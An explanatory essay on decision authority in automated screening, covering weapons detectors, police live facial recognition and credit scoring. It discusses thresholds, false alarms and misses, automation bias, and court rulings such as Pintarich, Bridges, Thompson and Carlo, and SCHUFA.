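# Who Decides in Automated Screening: Detection Systems, Thresholds and Human Operators

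## How an automated screening system works, from sensor to search

Automated screening uses sensors and software to examine people, bags or faces and pick out a few for closer attention. Stadiums, schools, theatres, hospitals and shops use it to look for weapons or for people they have banned, and police forces use it to look for wanted people in a crowd. The companies that sell these systems and the authorities that run them usually say that the software finds patterns and a person decides what to do about them. Some critics say that staff follow the software so regularly that its output already is the decision. Others say that whoever adjusted the software beforehand made the real decision. The dispute is about decision authority, meaning the power to settle, in law or in practice, what happens to the person screened, and much of it depends on what happens in the few seconds between the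 sensor and the search.

### A visitor at the gate

A woman arrives at a football stadium with friends, carrying a phone, keys and a bag with a laptop in it. She walks through a weapons detector at a normal pace, without emptying her pockets. Suppose the detector is an Evolv Express, a model on sale since 2019. Its vendor, the company that builds and sells it, is Evolv Technologies of Massachusetts. The stadium is the deployer, the organization that uses the system and chooses among its settings. The guard beside the lane is the operator, the person who sees the system's signals and acts on them.

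Screening starts with a sensor. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, brought a case against Evolv over the advertising of its screening device. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) wrote that the device uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of concealed objects. At this stage, the only people who have arguably decided anything are the engineers who chose what to measure.

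Software then compares the reading with what it has learned about weapons and harmless objects. An academic interviewed for CBS News' *Minnesota State Capitol's new security system uses AI. Here's how it works* described this step as "matching what it sees against learned examples", thousands of them. The comparison generally produces a score, which measures only how closely the reading resembles what the system looks for. Her keys might score low and her laptop higher.

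Programmers have a fair amount of influence here because they choose the examples and labels that determine what the system treats as looking like a weapon. They keep that influence after the sale. According to Evolv Technologies' *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, the company trains its models on its own data, including some collected by detectors in customers' buildings, and supplies new algorithms through software updates. The same bag could therefore get a different score after an update, even if nobody at the stadium decided to change anything.

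A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the score at or above which the system raises an alert that a person or bag should be checked. Vendors of weapons detectors call the choice of threshold a sensitivity setting, and Evolv's customers can change theirs through a web portal or a phone app. A venue manager, or anyone else at the stadium with the login, therefore arguably helps decide which people and bags are flagged.

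If the woman's score stays below the threshold, the system raises no alert and she walks in. This is called clearance. It is easy to overlook because nobody does anything, but it is what happens to most visitors wherever a detector of this kind keeps a crowd moving.

Suppose instead that the laptop pushes the score above the threshold. A tablet next to the lane displays a red box around the part of her body or bag where the object seems to be, and the guard asks her to step aside for a secondary check, which is the search, second look or questioning that follows an alert. He opens the bag, finds a laptop and lets her through. If he had found a gun, he would presumably have turned her away or called the police, though that depends on the site's rules. CBS News noted that people with a valid permit may still carry firearms inside the Minnesota State Capitol. A correct alert at that checkpoint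 can therefore end with the gun's owner walking into the building, because lawmakers or officials decided whom to admit long before the detector arrived.

### Two ways of being wrong

The laptop alert was a false alarm, an alert on someone or something harmless. The opposite error is a miss, when the system gives no alert even though the item or person sought is there. The FTC alleged both errors in its complaint, claiming that Express scanners in schools had flagged laptops, binders and water bottles, and had reportedly failed to detect a knife that someone brought into a school in October 2022 and that was used in a stabbing.

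When the system raises a false alarm, a guard can correct it within a minute or so, but when it misses something, he gets no signal to review. Research on alarms often deals with situations in which operators can catch a miss more easily. In *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014), students watched simulated engine gauges with the help of an alarm that sometimes failed to go off, and they could look at the gauges themselves while the alarm was silent. A stadium guard has no gauge to look at. He can watch the woman's face and the way she carries her bag, but he couldn't interpret the electromagnetic reading even if he had it.

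How often an alert is correct depends heavily on the base rate, the share of people screened who carry the item or are the person sought. For guns at ordinary entrances, this rate is tiny. Evolv advertises that it screens more than 4 million people and detects more than 500 firearms each day, or roughly one firearm for every 8,000 people. This is only a rough guide to the base rate because it omits guns the detectors missed, ignores other weapons, and combines schools and hospitals with stadiums. At that rate, a crowd of 45,000 would include five or six guns. If the system also raised an alert on one harmless visitor in a hundred, guards would make about 450 fruitless searches to find them. Guards therefore learn from experience that most alerts come from harmless items such as laptops.

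### The same chain with a face

A shop or arena that wants to keep banned people out follows the same steps. A camera films people at the door. Software turns each face into a set of numbers, compares it with those computed from photographs on a list, and gives a score for how alike two faces are. If the score is above the threshold, an operator gets an alert, typically with the two pictures side by side, and may go over and speak to the person. Comparing people with a list as they pass the camera is usually called live facial recognition. A false alarm is an alert for a stranger who resembles someone on the list, and a miss is a banned person who enters without triggering an alert.

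Face matching differs from the gate in two ways. The operator can compare the two photographs and form his own view, whereas the guard cannot examine an electromagnetic field. The person who put the face on the list can also be said to have decided. A correct match establishes that this is the man in the photograph, but not that he deserved the ban, and nobody at the door is likely to reopen that question.

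### Where the alert belongs

Human-factors research, the study of how people and machines work together, has a standard way of taking such chains apart. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wrote for designers who had to choose which functions to automate and how far. Their model divides a task into four stages:

1. Acquiring information. At the gate, the sensor does this.
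2. Analysing the information. The software computes a score and compares it with the threshold.
3. Selecting a decision: search her, question her, wave her through, call the police.
4. Carrying the decision out. The guard's hands go into the bag.

Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from not at all to completely. Bag screening shows why it is useful to consider the stages separately. At a conventional X-ray belt, the machine acquires the image and a trained person analyses it. Evolv's bag scanner, eXpedite, also does the analysis, and Evolv Technologies says it needs no screen for an operator to review X-ray images. In both cases a guard still searches the bag, so an observer who looked only at that last stage might conclude that nothing had changed.

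Onnasch and colleagues place alarm systems in the first two stages, where the alarm takes over sensing and evaluation and leaves the human to choose a response and carry it out. They add that responding to an imperfect alarm is always a decision under uncertainty, because the operator has to judge how far to rely on it. These researchers have no detector to sell, and their account is close to what vendors say.

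There are good reasons to doubt that the screening system at a stadium gate only does analysis, one being that it applies a threshold. If it only produced a score, the guard would have to judge whether the score was high enough to justify stopping a visitor. An alert without a score has that judgement built in. Someone had to decide how many harmless visitors it is worth stopping to catch one weapon, which can't be determined from the scanner's measurements of a handbag.

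*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, an experimental paper from the same field, ranks alarms by how much work they take over. A simple master alarm signals that something is wrong. A more advanced alarm identifies the specific critical situation, which is still analysis. A system that also recommends a response has moved into decision-making. The red box on the tablet falls somewhere between the last two. Taken literally, it only marks a place, but Evolv advertises it as "showing exactly who and where to search", which is advice on how to respond.

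House rules can extend the alert's role further. If the manager has told staff to search everyone the tablet marks, the selection was made when the manager wrote the rule, and the guard is left with only the fourth stage, carrying out the search. Older scales of automation don't describe this arrangement well. MITRE, an American research organisation, summarises one from 1995 with five levels, running from no automation through decision support (the system suggests, the human decides and acts) to full automation. At every level, whoever decides also acts. At the gate, the manager can make the decision in advance and a guard can carry it out, a division that the four-stage model can represent.

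The model is useful for naming the parts of the chain, but it doesn't predict what a tired guard will do with his three-hundredth laptop. Jamieson and Skraaning, discussing later criticism of such schemes, accepted that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

Still, the classification matters in practice. *Trust, Automation Bias and Aversion* (Gsenger and Strle, 2021), a review centred on credit scoring, reports research suggesting that people are less likely to follow a system uncritically when it supports their analysis than when it recommends a specific action. If an alert is really a recommendation to search, there is more reason to worry that guards will follow it uncritically.

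### The right to decide, the choice that counts, and the blame

Part of the dispute is about what the question "who decided?" means, not about sensors. It can mean who had the formal right to decide, whose choice actually determined the outcome, or who takes the blame afterwards, and these may be different people.

It is usually easiest to identify who has the formal right to decide. The stadium, not the detector, has the legal power to refuse someone entry, and the guard acts on the stadium's behalf.

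Actual influence is harder to determine. A rough test is whether a different choice by a person would have changed the outcome. The woman with the laptop would have walked straight in if the manager had picked a less sensitive setting or if the guard had waved her on, so both influenced that search. When the system misses a visitor's weapon, the guard has no choice to make, short of searching people at random or on a hunch, and the scoring and the threshold determine the outcome.

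Public authorities have defended screening tools by saying that the tools don't make the decisions, even when they may influence them. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, describes a tool the UK Home Office used from 2015 to 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, with nationality as one factor. Applicants rated riskier got more scrutiny. Campaigners challenged the tool as discriminatory. The Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", then dropped it in August 2020 before a court could hear the case. The reply may well have been accurate about formal authority, but it doesn't address how many applicants were refused who would have been approved with less scrutiny. Palmiotto argues more broadly that automation tends to split decision-making into segments without removing the human, which also fairly describes the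 stadium gate.

Sometimes a person has the right to decide but little practical freedom to do so. Gsenger and Strle cite police officers who are allowed to deviate from the patrol route that predictive software recommends, but follow it because they have to justify their choice only if they deviate.

Blame can fall on people who did not make the relevant decisions. In the Evolv case, the FTC pursued the vendor for what it had told customers about the product. The complaint did not depend on who had let the knife into the school, and school officials were the ones who could adjust the scanner's sensitivity afterwards. A guard who searches the wrong person may face immediate anger, even though the guard chose neither the score nor the threshold.

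There are four competing views about who makes the decisions in automated screening. Vendors and many authorities say that the system only analyses, and that the decision belongs to the person who chooses whether to stop, search or admit someone. A second view is that a score people routinely follow is already a decision, whatever the rules say about the human who carries it out. A third is that whoever sets the threshold decides, because the threshold determines in advance which readings lead to a search and which visitors nobody will look at. The fourth is that programmers, vendors, managers and guards share the authority, and that each person's share can be measured by how much the outcomes change when that person chooses differently.

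## The view that the system analyses and a person decides

People who sell security systems tend to describe screening as a division of labour. In *The Future of Decision Making in Security*, Reichman wrote that "AI flags anomalies, and people decide what to do." He runs the company Ai-RGUS and sits on an advisory board of the Security Industry Association, an American trade body. A trade-press article, *What still requires human judgement in the age of AI-driven security systems*, collects similar remarks from other executives, including Kurt Takahashi of Netwatch, who said that automation "doesn't make the final call".

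The same article warns installers that overstating what AI does on its own can create liability. The industry therefore has a commercial reason to say that people decide, whether or not they do. This motive is a good reason to check the claim, but it doesn't refute it, and the argument for the claim is stronger than the industry's slogans.

### An alert as evidence

A dog trained to smell drugs in airport luggage barks at a suitcase, and an officer opens it. The dog has a better sense of smell than any person there, and the officer may open every suitcase it barks at, but few people would say that the dog decided to search the luggage. It reacted to a smell, without knowing what the law forbids or whether the suitcase belongs to a vet who carries the drug legally.

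On this view, an alert from a weapons detector or a face-matching camera is evidence, possibly excellent evidence, that something is there, but it doesn't settle what to do about it. A correct alert for a gun can end with one visitor being kept out of a stadium and with a permit holder being let into the Minnesota State Capitol, which would be hard to explain if the alert were the decision.

Deciding also seems to require that one could have done otherwise. Software that gets the same reading at the same threshold will normally raise the same alert every time. A guard, unlike the software, can look at a frightened teenager and let the matter go. He can also give a reason for what he did, and others can tell him it was a bad one. Even if his only reason is that the machine flagged someone, he has chosen to treat that as reason enough and can be asked to defend the choice.

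An obvious worry is that guards follow nearly every alert. The best answer is that agreement is not surrender. A doctor who treats almost every patient whose blood test shows an infection has not handed her decisions to the laboratory. She follows the test because it is usually right, and she would presumably stop if the patient in front of her plainly didn't fit the result. So what matters is what people do when they have good evidence that an alert is wrong, and the share of alerts they follow doesn't reveal that. (Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output over other evidence, test this directly.)

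There is also a moral argument for insisting that a person decided, because it keeps somebody answerable to the visitor. If the machine decided, the guard, his manager and the venue could all deny responsibility.

Jason Crawforth of the company SWEAR, one of the executives in the trade-press article, said that people must still decide "what evidence is sufficient, what risks are acceptable". That is true, but at a stadium gate the person who decides these things is mostly whoever chose the threshold. The claim that "a person decides" can therefore be correct without referring to the guard, whom most people picture when they hear it.

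### A letter that was not a decision

In a dispute about a tax bill, an Australian court came close to making a mind part of the legal definition of a decision. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. An official spoke to both men, typed some details into a computer template for bulk letters, and had a letter sent without reading it. The letter stated that the tax office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, described as a "payout figure" that included interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich took out a bank loan and paid on time. The tax office later told him that he still owed the interest.

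Pintarich argued that the letter had already waived most of the interest, so the office couldn't decide the matter again. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Moshinsky and Derrington ruled against him, with Kerr dissenting. All three judges thought that he had read the letter in the natural way. But the majority held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The official had never reached a conclusion about the interest, and he wrongly thought that he lacked the authority to waive so much. The letter was therefore an outward act but not a decision.

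This reasoning appeals to anyone who believes that only people decide, because it means a computer's official-looking result isn't a decision until somebody has made up their mind. But the case is weak support for that view. The computer system in it was a letter template that didn't evaluate anything, and Moshinsky and Derrington called the circumstances quite unusual. They also accepted that their two-part description might not fit every legal question.

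The two-part test would also have an awkward result for a gate that locked by itself whenever a score passed the threshold, with no employee watching. Nobody would have decided to keep the visitor out, so she would have no decision to challenge. The ruling helped the tax office in the same way, by letting it disown a letter that Pintarich had relied on. A guard who opens his three-hundredth bag without a thought hasn't clearly gone through a mental process of reaching a conclusion either, so the majority's reasoning supports the human-decides view only where the human actually thinks.

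Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that decisions usually involve a human mental process, but warned that this may be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because government departments already use automated systems to decide in bulk. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He thought it was enough that the official was doing his job, had the authority to waive the interest, and meant to send a letter. An official who signs a badly typed letter without checking it can't later say he decided nothing, and Kerr saw no reason to treat a template letter differently. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare.

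Under his approach, if an authority let a system turn people away as part of its ordinary business, each refusal would count as the authority's decision, whether or not an employee had considered it. This seems the better rule for the person being screened. The authority, rather than the software, would still be the decider because it answers for the result, but a decision would no longer require anyone to have thought about it.

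A French law of 2023 took another route by allowing algorithmic video surveillance at the Paris Olympics but barring the use of the software's output as the sole basis for any individual decision. The law doesn't define a decision, but it permits one based on both an alert and a person's review of it. Laws on human review differ on how careful that review must be.

### What the Metropolitan Police say happens after an alert

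London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) gives perhaps the most detailed official version of the view that the system analyses and a person decides. When its cameras raise an alert for someone on the watchlist, the list of people the police are looking for, officers judge whether the match is plausible and what to do about it. Under the Met's policy of September 2024, which Holgate and Farbey (2026) quote at length in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, an alert must not automatically lead to officers approaching someone, and officers should not treat an alert alone as sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention.

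The policy also says that, subject to the officers' assessment, "the general expectation" is that they will engage with the person. Officers can therefore choose to do nothing, but that is meant to be the exception. This is like the stadium manager's house rule, but less strict.

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists results for each deployment of its live facial recognition cameras. In the first four rows, covering Ilford, Harrow, Harlesden and Hammersmith in early January, the cameras scanned about 61,000 faces and raised 33 alerts, none of them recorded as false. Officers made 15 arrests, four alerts had some other outcome, and 14 ended in no action, so an alert doesn't always lead to an arrest. The rows don't separate people whom officers stopped and released from people they never approached, so they can't show how much officers weighed each alert before deciding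 what to do.

The force's overall totals look inconsistent at first, mostly because they cover different periods. For arrests:

- The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives 962 for the year from September 2024 to September 2025, and more than 1,400 in total by the time of that report.
- The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, from April 2026, gives more than 2,100. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* explains that this counts from the start of 2024.
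- The IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six-month facial recognition trial in London* (2026) gives 170 for a trial in Croydon between October 2025 and March 2026. These are presumably part of the 2,100.

The counts of false alerts are a little harder to reconcile. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that the force's review found ten in the year to September 2025. Eight of them involved black people, though the Met said this figure came from a very small sample. Holgate and Farbey give 12 for the period from 1 January to 10 October 2025. Both counts could be right, because the judges record no false alerts in the last months of 2024 and two more could have occurred just after the review period ended. But the Met also gives 12 for the whole of 2025, so either there were no more false alerts after 10 October or the force reused the earlier count.

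The sources also disagree on how many faces the cameras scanned in 2025. The Met says more than three million, which is also its figure for the year to September. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology, says 4.2 million. Both can be true, since 4.2 million is more than three million, and the difference matters little here. Twelve false alerts would mean one for every 250,000 faces if the cameras scanned three million, and one for every 350,000 if they scanned 4.2 million.

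These numbers support the view in one respect. Unlike alerts from weapons detectors, alerts on London's streets are nearly always correct, so an officer who takes one seriously is following good evidence. Even from January to early September 2024, when the rate of false alerts was higher, only about one alert in fifty was false.

The few errors are better evidence about human judgement. Of the 12 false alerts up to October 2025, four led to no contact between police and the person flagged. According to the Met, none of that year's false alerts led to an arrest. Officers may have caught those four mistakes by looking at the pictures, or they may have lost sight of somebody in a crowd. In the other eight cases, they approached the wrong person and later let them go. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the human check is better at preventing arrests than stops.

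Even when an alert is correct, the officer may have little left to decide. Many people are on a watchlist because a court has ordered their arrest. By the time an officer confirms that someone is the person named in the warrant, a judge has already decided that they should be arrested, probably weeks earlier.

### Judges who worried about human discretion

English courts have dealt with police use of live facial recognition twice, and both times the argument was that police officers had too much discretion. In the first case, *Bridges v South Wales Police*, Ed Bridges challenged his local force's use of the technology under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and requires any interference with it to be "in accordance with the law". He lost in 2019 but won on this point at the Court of Appeal in 2020. According to Holgate and Farbey's summary of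 the appeal ruling, the force's rules didn't make clear who could be put on a watchlist or where the cameras could be used, and left both decisions too much to individual officers.

The appeal judges were therefore looking for decisions made before any camera was switched on. They were reassured that the system automatically deleted the data of everyone who didn't match, almost at once and without any officer seeing it, and they regarded this as crucial. They also thought the effect was negligible on a passer-by in Bridges's position, who was not on the list and whom nobody stopped.

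The human-decides view leaves out the people who don't trigger an alert. In those four January outings, officers had 33 alerts to consider, and nobody considered the other 60,000 or so faces. Officers couldn't have, because the Met's system blurs the faces of people who don't trigger an alert. If every screening outcome needs a human decider, almost all of these outcomes lacked one. Defenders can fairly answer that nothing happens to people the system ignores on a street. This answer is weaker at a stadium, where clearance admits somebody to a building full of people relying on the check.

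The second case began after a wrong match led officers to stop Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people affected by violence, near London Bridge in February 2024. He brought the claim with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. During the case the Met replaced its policy, and the two claimants challenged the new one instead. They accepted that the police have the power to use live facial recognition, but complained that the new policy still let officers put the cameras in almost any busy place.

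Much of the argument concerned "crime hotspots", small areas where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for that part of London. The claimants' expert, a professor of operational research, estimated that hotspots and the routes to them covered 85 per cent of the Met's territory. He later lowered the estimate to 62 per cent after limiting his analysis to roads. The Met replied that the places within hotspots where officers could set up the equipment made up only 7.6 per cent of London.

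The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. Holgate and Farbey held that breadth alone doesn't make a discretion unlawful, so the share of London open to cameras doesn't by itself decide whether the policy is lawful. The law forbids a power so loose that its use depends on an official's whim, as with an earlier British stop-and-search power that officers could use on a hunch. The judges found that the Met's policy limits the cameras' use through permitted purposes, defined categories of wanted people, written authorisation, and a required assessment of whether each deployment is proportionate. Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case* quotes their conclusion that the policy "contains adequate and lawful constraints".

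Thompson said he planned to appeal, and Big Brother Watch started raising money for it. The appeal is not yet pending, because claimants in such cases first need a court's permission.

The judges wrote that they were not concerned with the merits of live facial recognition, and the claimants had not argued that its use was disproportionate. Sir Mark Rowley, the head of the Met, therefore overstated the judgment when he said it confirmed that the force was right to use the technology. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that the narrow framing of the challenge left significant questions unanswered. An important one here is whether officers on the street use the judgement given to them by the rule that an alert mustn't lead automatically to a stop. The court read that rule and treated the policy's chain of command as a protection against arbitrary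 conduct, but it excluded Carlo's evidence about how the policy worked in practice as irrelevant to the legal question.

### Thompson's stop

The judgment didn't rule on the stop itself either. The stop had taken place under the old policy, and the Met had settled that part of the claim by paying Thompson. The stop is still the best objection to the idea that a person decides.

The camera had matched Thompson with his brother, who was on the watchlist because a court had issued a warrant for his arrest. The brother was accused of breaching bail after allegedly seriously injuring Thompson. In Holgate and Farbey's account, officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the list but questioned him anyway, made him prove who he was, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. Big Brother Watch says that they held him for more than 20 minutes and inspected him for scars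 and tattoos, although he had shown them several identity documents. Its earlier page, *Met Police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition*, gives the time as almost 30 minutes.

Thompson told reporters that his bank cards and passport weren't enough to convince the police. But according to the judgment, a copy of his passport photograph on his phone allowed officers to confirm his identity, and they let him go after looking at information about his brother on the national police database. Both accounts could be accurate if the officers accepted the passport only after checking the database.

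The case seems to count against the view because it helps distinguish relying on a system from surrendering judgment to it. The officers had evidence that the alert was wrong, and they had doubts of their own. If a person was weighing the evidence, it is hard to see why an innocent man with identification came so close to being arrested.

Defenders can reply that people did everything Thompson complains of. The software only reported, correctly, that his face closely resembled a face on the list. Officers chose to ask for his fingerprints and threaten him, could have chosen not to, and eventually ended the stop because of information that the camera didn't have. A shopkeeper who mistook him for his brother and called the police might have caused much the same scene, and nobody would say that the shopkeeper had detained him. Blaming "a computer error", as Thompson did, arguably lets the officers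 off too lightly.

I think this reply is right about who was answerable, as the Met's payment seems to suggest, although the force settled and so no court ever found that it had acted unlawfully. The reply offers less reassurance about human judgement as a safeguard. The officers apparently didn't simply believe the alert, but it shifted the burden of proof to Thompson. He had been walking home and didn't have to explain himself to the police, but after the alert he had to show that he wasn't somebody else, and the officers' doubts were not enough to release him.

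Comparing the two photographs was of limited help, because brothers whom the software confuses will often look alike to an officer too. The useful evidence came from his documents and the police database. A guard at a stadium gate can get independent evidence quickly by opening the bag. On the street it takes longer, and the person flagged spends that time with the police.

It isn't clear that the new policy would have spared Thompson. It says that an alert alone should not justify detention and that officers should make further enquiries first, but for Thompson such enquiries were a large part of the ordeal.

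## The view that a score which people follow is already a decision

The officers who stopped Shaun Thompson doubted the alert and had some way to check it. A bank clerk looking at a low credit score may have no doubts and no way to check the score. If he refuses nearly everyone whose score is low, the score is a preparation for his decision only on paper. People who hold this view say the score is already the decision and the clerk's signature only puts it into effect.

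People who hold this view can accept that the clerk had the authority to lend the money, but they argue that authority nobody uses doesn't protect the applicant. It also matters whom she can ask for reasons, because European data-protection law gives people some rights when a decision is automated, including a right to an explanation. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, had to decide who owed that explanation in a case about a loan.

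### A refused loan in Germany

The judgment, printed in full with Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, concerned SCHUFA, a German company that supplies lenders with credit scores. SCHUFA assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts from the group's past behaviour whether she will repay. A lender turned down a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA gave it unfavourable information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to delete some that she said was wrong.

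SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it treated the factors in the score and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Sellers of weapons detectors similarly say that guards make the decisions.

OQ complained to the data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether the score itself fell under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice treats this as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The article exempts decisions that are necessary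 for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

According to Noguera, companies had generally assumed they could stay outside Article 22 by having a human make the final decision. In OQ's case, she writes, a bank employee had done so.

In December 2023 the court got past the employee by examining the score instead of the refusal. It applied three conditions:

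- There must be a decision, a word that the GDPR doesn't define. The court read it broadly enough to include calculating a score, partly because the regulation's preamble says that a decision "may include a measure".
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. This was easy to show, since nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that when someone applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases".

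The court concluded that producing a score is an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, perform or end a contract.

The bank employee hardly matters in this reasoning. The judges treated the score itself as the decision, so his conduct was relevant only as evidence of the score's effect, which is greater when bank staff follow the score more closely. They didn't ask how long he had spent on the application or whether he had thought about it.

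The judges also worried that OQ could ask both companies why her score was low and get an explanation from neither, even if both answered honestly. The bank generally couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA could reply that it had made no decision and therefore owed her no detailed explanation. If the score counts as a decision, SCHUFA, which has the information, also has the duty to explain.

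This is a good reason for the ruling, but it is about what would happen to people if only the bank's action counted as a decision. It doesn't show that SCHUFA decided anything in the ordinary sense. Legislators could presumably have closed the same gap by requiring scoring companies to explain their scores, whether or not the scores counted as decisions.

The judgment is also weaker evidence about how bank employees use scores than it may seem. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding by the Wiesbaden court. That court's question to the Court of Justice already contained the words "draws strongly". The Court of Justice therefore settled what follows if lenders rely heavily on a score, without examining how any particular bank used one. It did not rule that SCHUFA's scoring was illegal, but left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether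 German law validly authorised it.

### Refused within a minute

An Austrian case shows what the ruling can mean in practice. In October 2023 a service company applied online for an electricity and gas contract on a customer's behalf. The supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, sent a welcome email and, within the same minute, a second message rejecting the customer because of his credit rating. Austria's data-protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, reasoned in its *Bescheid* (2025), a formal ruling, that nobody could have checked the application, queried a database, made a decision and written the message in that time.

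The rating came from a credit agency, KSV1870. The customer said that his score was 403, on a scale where higher is worse. The authority inferred from a letter by the supplier that the supplier's system automatically rejected anyone with a score of 400 or more. KSV1870 called its score a simple recommendation and said it had no influence over the supplier's criteria. The authority disagreed, following the SCHUFA judgment. It found that the score had been a decisive criterion for the rejection, and perhaps the only one, so KSV1870 had also made an automated decision.

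Both companies had made an automated decision, but only KSV1870 had broken Article 22. The authority accepted that the supplier needed automation to conclude contracts, since it received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month. Spending half an hour checking each of 6,000 applications would take 3,000 hours a month, the work of about 18 full-time employees. KSV1870 couldn't use the exception for contracts because it had no contract with the customer and wasn't negotiating one. The customer hadn't consented to the scoring, and the authority found no law that authorised it.

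The result is slightly strange, because the supplier had apparently chosen the limit of 400 and had itself turned him away. With a limit of 410, he would have got his electricity on the same score. But the supplier had no way of knowing whether his score of 403 was right. After he complained, KSV1870 rechecked the score by hand and gave him a better one. The supplier offered him a different tariff in January 2024, nearly three months after the rejection, but by then he had signed a less favourable contract elsewhere.

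The ruling's ban covers only this customer's data, and only scores used for automated decisions without his consent, as datenschutz notizen explains. That is narrower than the announcement by noyb (2025), the privacy group that represented the customer, which said the authority had forbidden "unlawful credit scoring". The case is also less relevant than SCHUFA to people who follow scores, because no person decided whether to follow this one.

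KSV1870's defence raises a real difficulty. Suppose it sends the same applicant's score of 403 to an electricity company and a bank. The electricity company's computer rejects him immediately, while the bank reads the score alongside his payslips and lends him the money. KSV1870 has done the same thing twice, yet on the court's test it has made a decision only in the first case, which is an odd way to define a decision.

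The view makes more sense as an account of responsibility. A company that sells scores can find out how its customers use them and write contracts accordingly. heise online's *Schufa ruling sets a precedent* reports that KSV1870's terms require customers to guarantee compliance with data-protection rules and to indemnify the agency, so KSV1870 already seems to have considered the risk of being held responsible.

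Calling a score a decision gives the person scored at least one practical benefit, a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in another Austrian case, which began when a mobile phone operator refused someone a contract costing 10 euros a month. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how the refusal was based on an automated credit check. According to the Datenschutzbehörde, the court held that a complicated formula isn't a sufficient explanation, but that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. OQ had wanted a similar explanation from SCHUFA.

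### The people nobody reviews

Both credit cases involved one person and one refusal, whereas screening systems sort whole crowds, and many of those people never meet a human. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, examined how Article 22 applies to processes with both automated and manual stages. One complication they identified is that a process can have adequate human input in general while some people get none.

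Suppose an employer receives 1,000 job applications. Software discards 900, and a manager carefully reads the remaining 100 and chooses someone. The employer can truthfully say that a person chooses every new hire, but even if the manager chooses very well, that doesn't help the 900 people whose applications she never saw. A regulator who watched only the manager would conclude that the process was working properly.

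Binns and Veale raised this difficulty too. An early automated step can rule out some outcomes before a human chooses, and attention to the final step can distract from what came earlier. Hildebrandt, who reviewed their article for Jotwell, considered this perhaps their most significant point, because earlier automated decisions shape the last person's options. Binns and Veale also asked where in such a process the decision lies, and whether its significance depends on its potential effects on people or only on its actual ones. They doubted that courts or regulators could find clear, fair and consistent answers for many realistic cases. Two years later, the SCHUFA judgment answered where the decision lies for credit scores on which lenders rely heavily.

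Sorting people into those who get human review and those who don't is therefore a decision about both groups. People who are reviewed face delay and possibly suspicion, but a reviewer can correct a mistake. The rest avoid the inconvenience, but nobody checks their results.

Some governments deliberately sort people this way to protect applicants. Under the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa, a computer approves an application automatically if it finds no match in its databases or risk indicators. If it finds one, a national official decides. Palmiotto describes a similar arrangement in Norway for family immigration and citizenship, where only approvals are fully automatic. She argues that Article 22 covers automatic approvals as well, because the equivalent EU rule for police refers to "adverse" legal effects and Article 22 does not.

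A weapons detector at a stadium sorts visitors in much the same way. In the earlier example, guards would search roughly one visitor in a hundred, and the software alone would clear the others.

Most of those visitors are glad to walk straight in and have little reason to insist on being searched. But a mistaken clearance mainly endangers other people in the crowd. Article 22 doesn't protect them, because it protects only the person about whom the automated decision is made. It may not apply at the gate at all if the detector measures metal without identifying anyone, since the GDPR covers only personal data.

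Vendors could answer that any selective check leaves most people unexamined. A guard who opens every tenth bag hasn't judged the other nine, and nobody accuses him of handing them over to a machine. That's fair, but nobody claims that he has checked the other nine, whereas staff treat a visitor as screened after a detector raises no alert. A visitor who feels safer because everyone has gone through the detector is relying on thousands of results that no person has looked at.

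### Automatic clearance of checked bags

Airports have long used this arrangement for checked luggage. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration puts most checked bags through machines that look for explosives. If the software raises no alarm, the bag normally continues to the aircraft without anyone seeing its image. If there is an alarm, an officer examines the image and can clear the bag. Colleagues check by hand any bags the officer can't clear. The European Union's 2015 aviation-security regulation lists explosive detection systems as a separate screening method, alongside X-ray machines and hand searches, and European airports also use automatic clearance.

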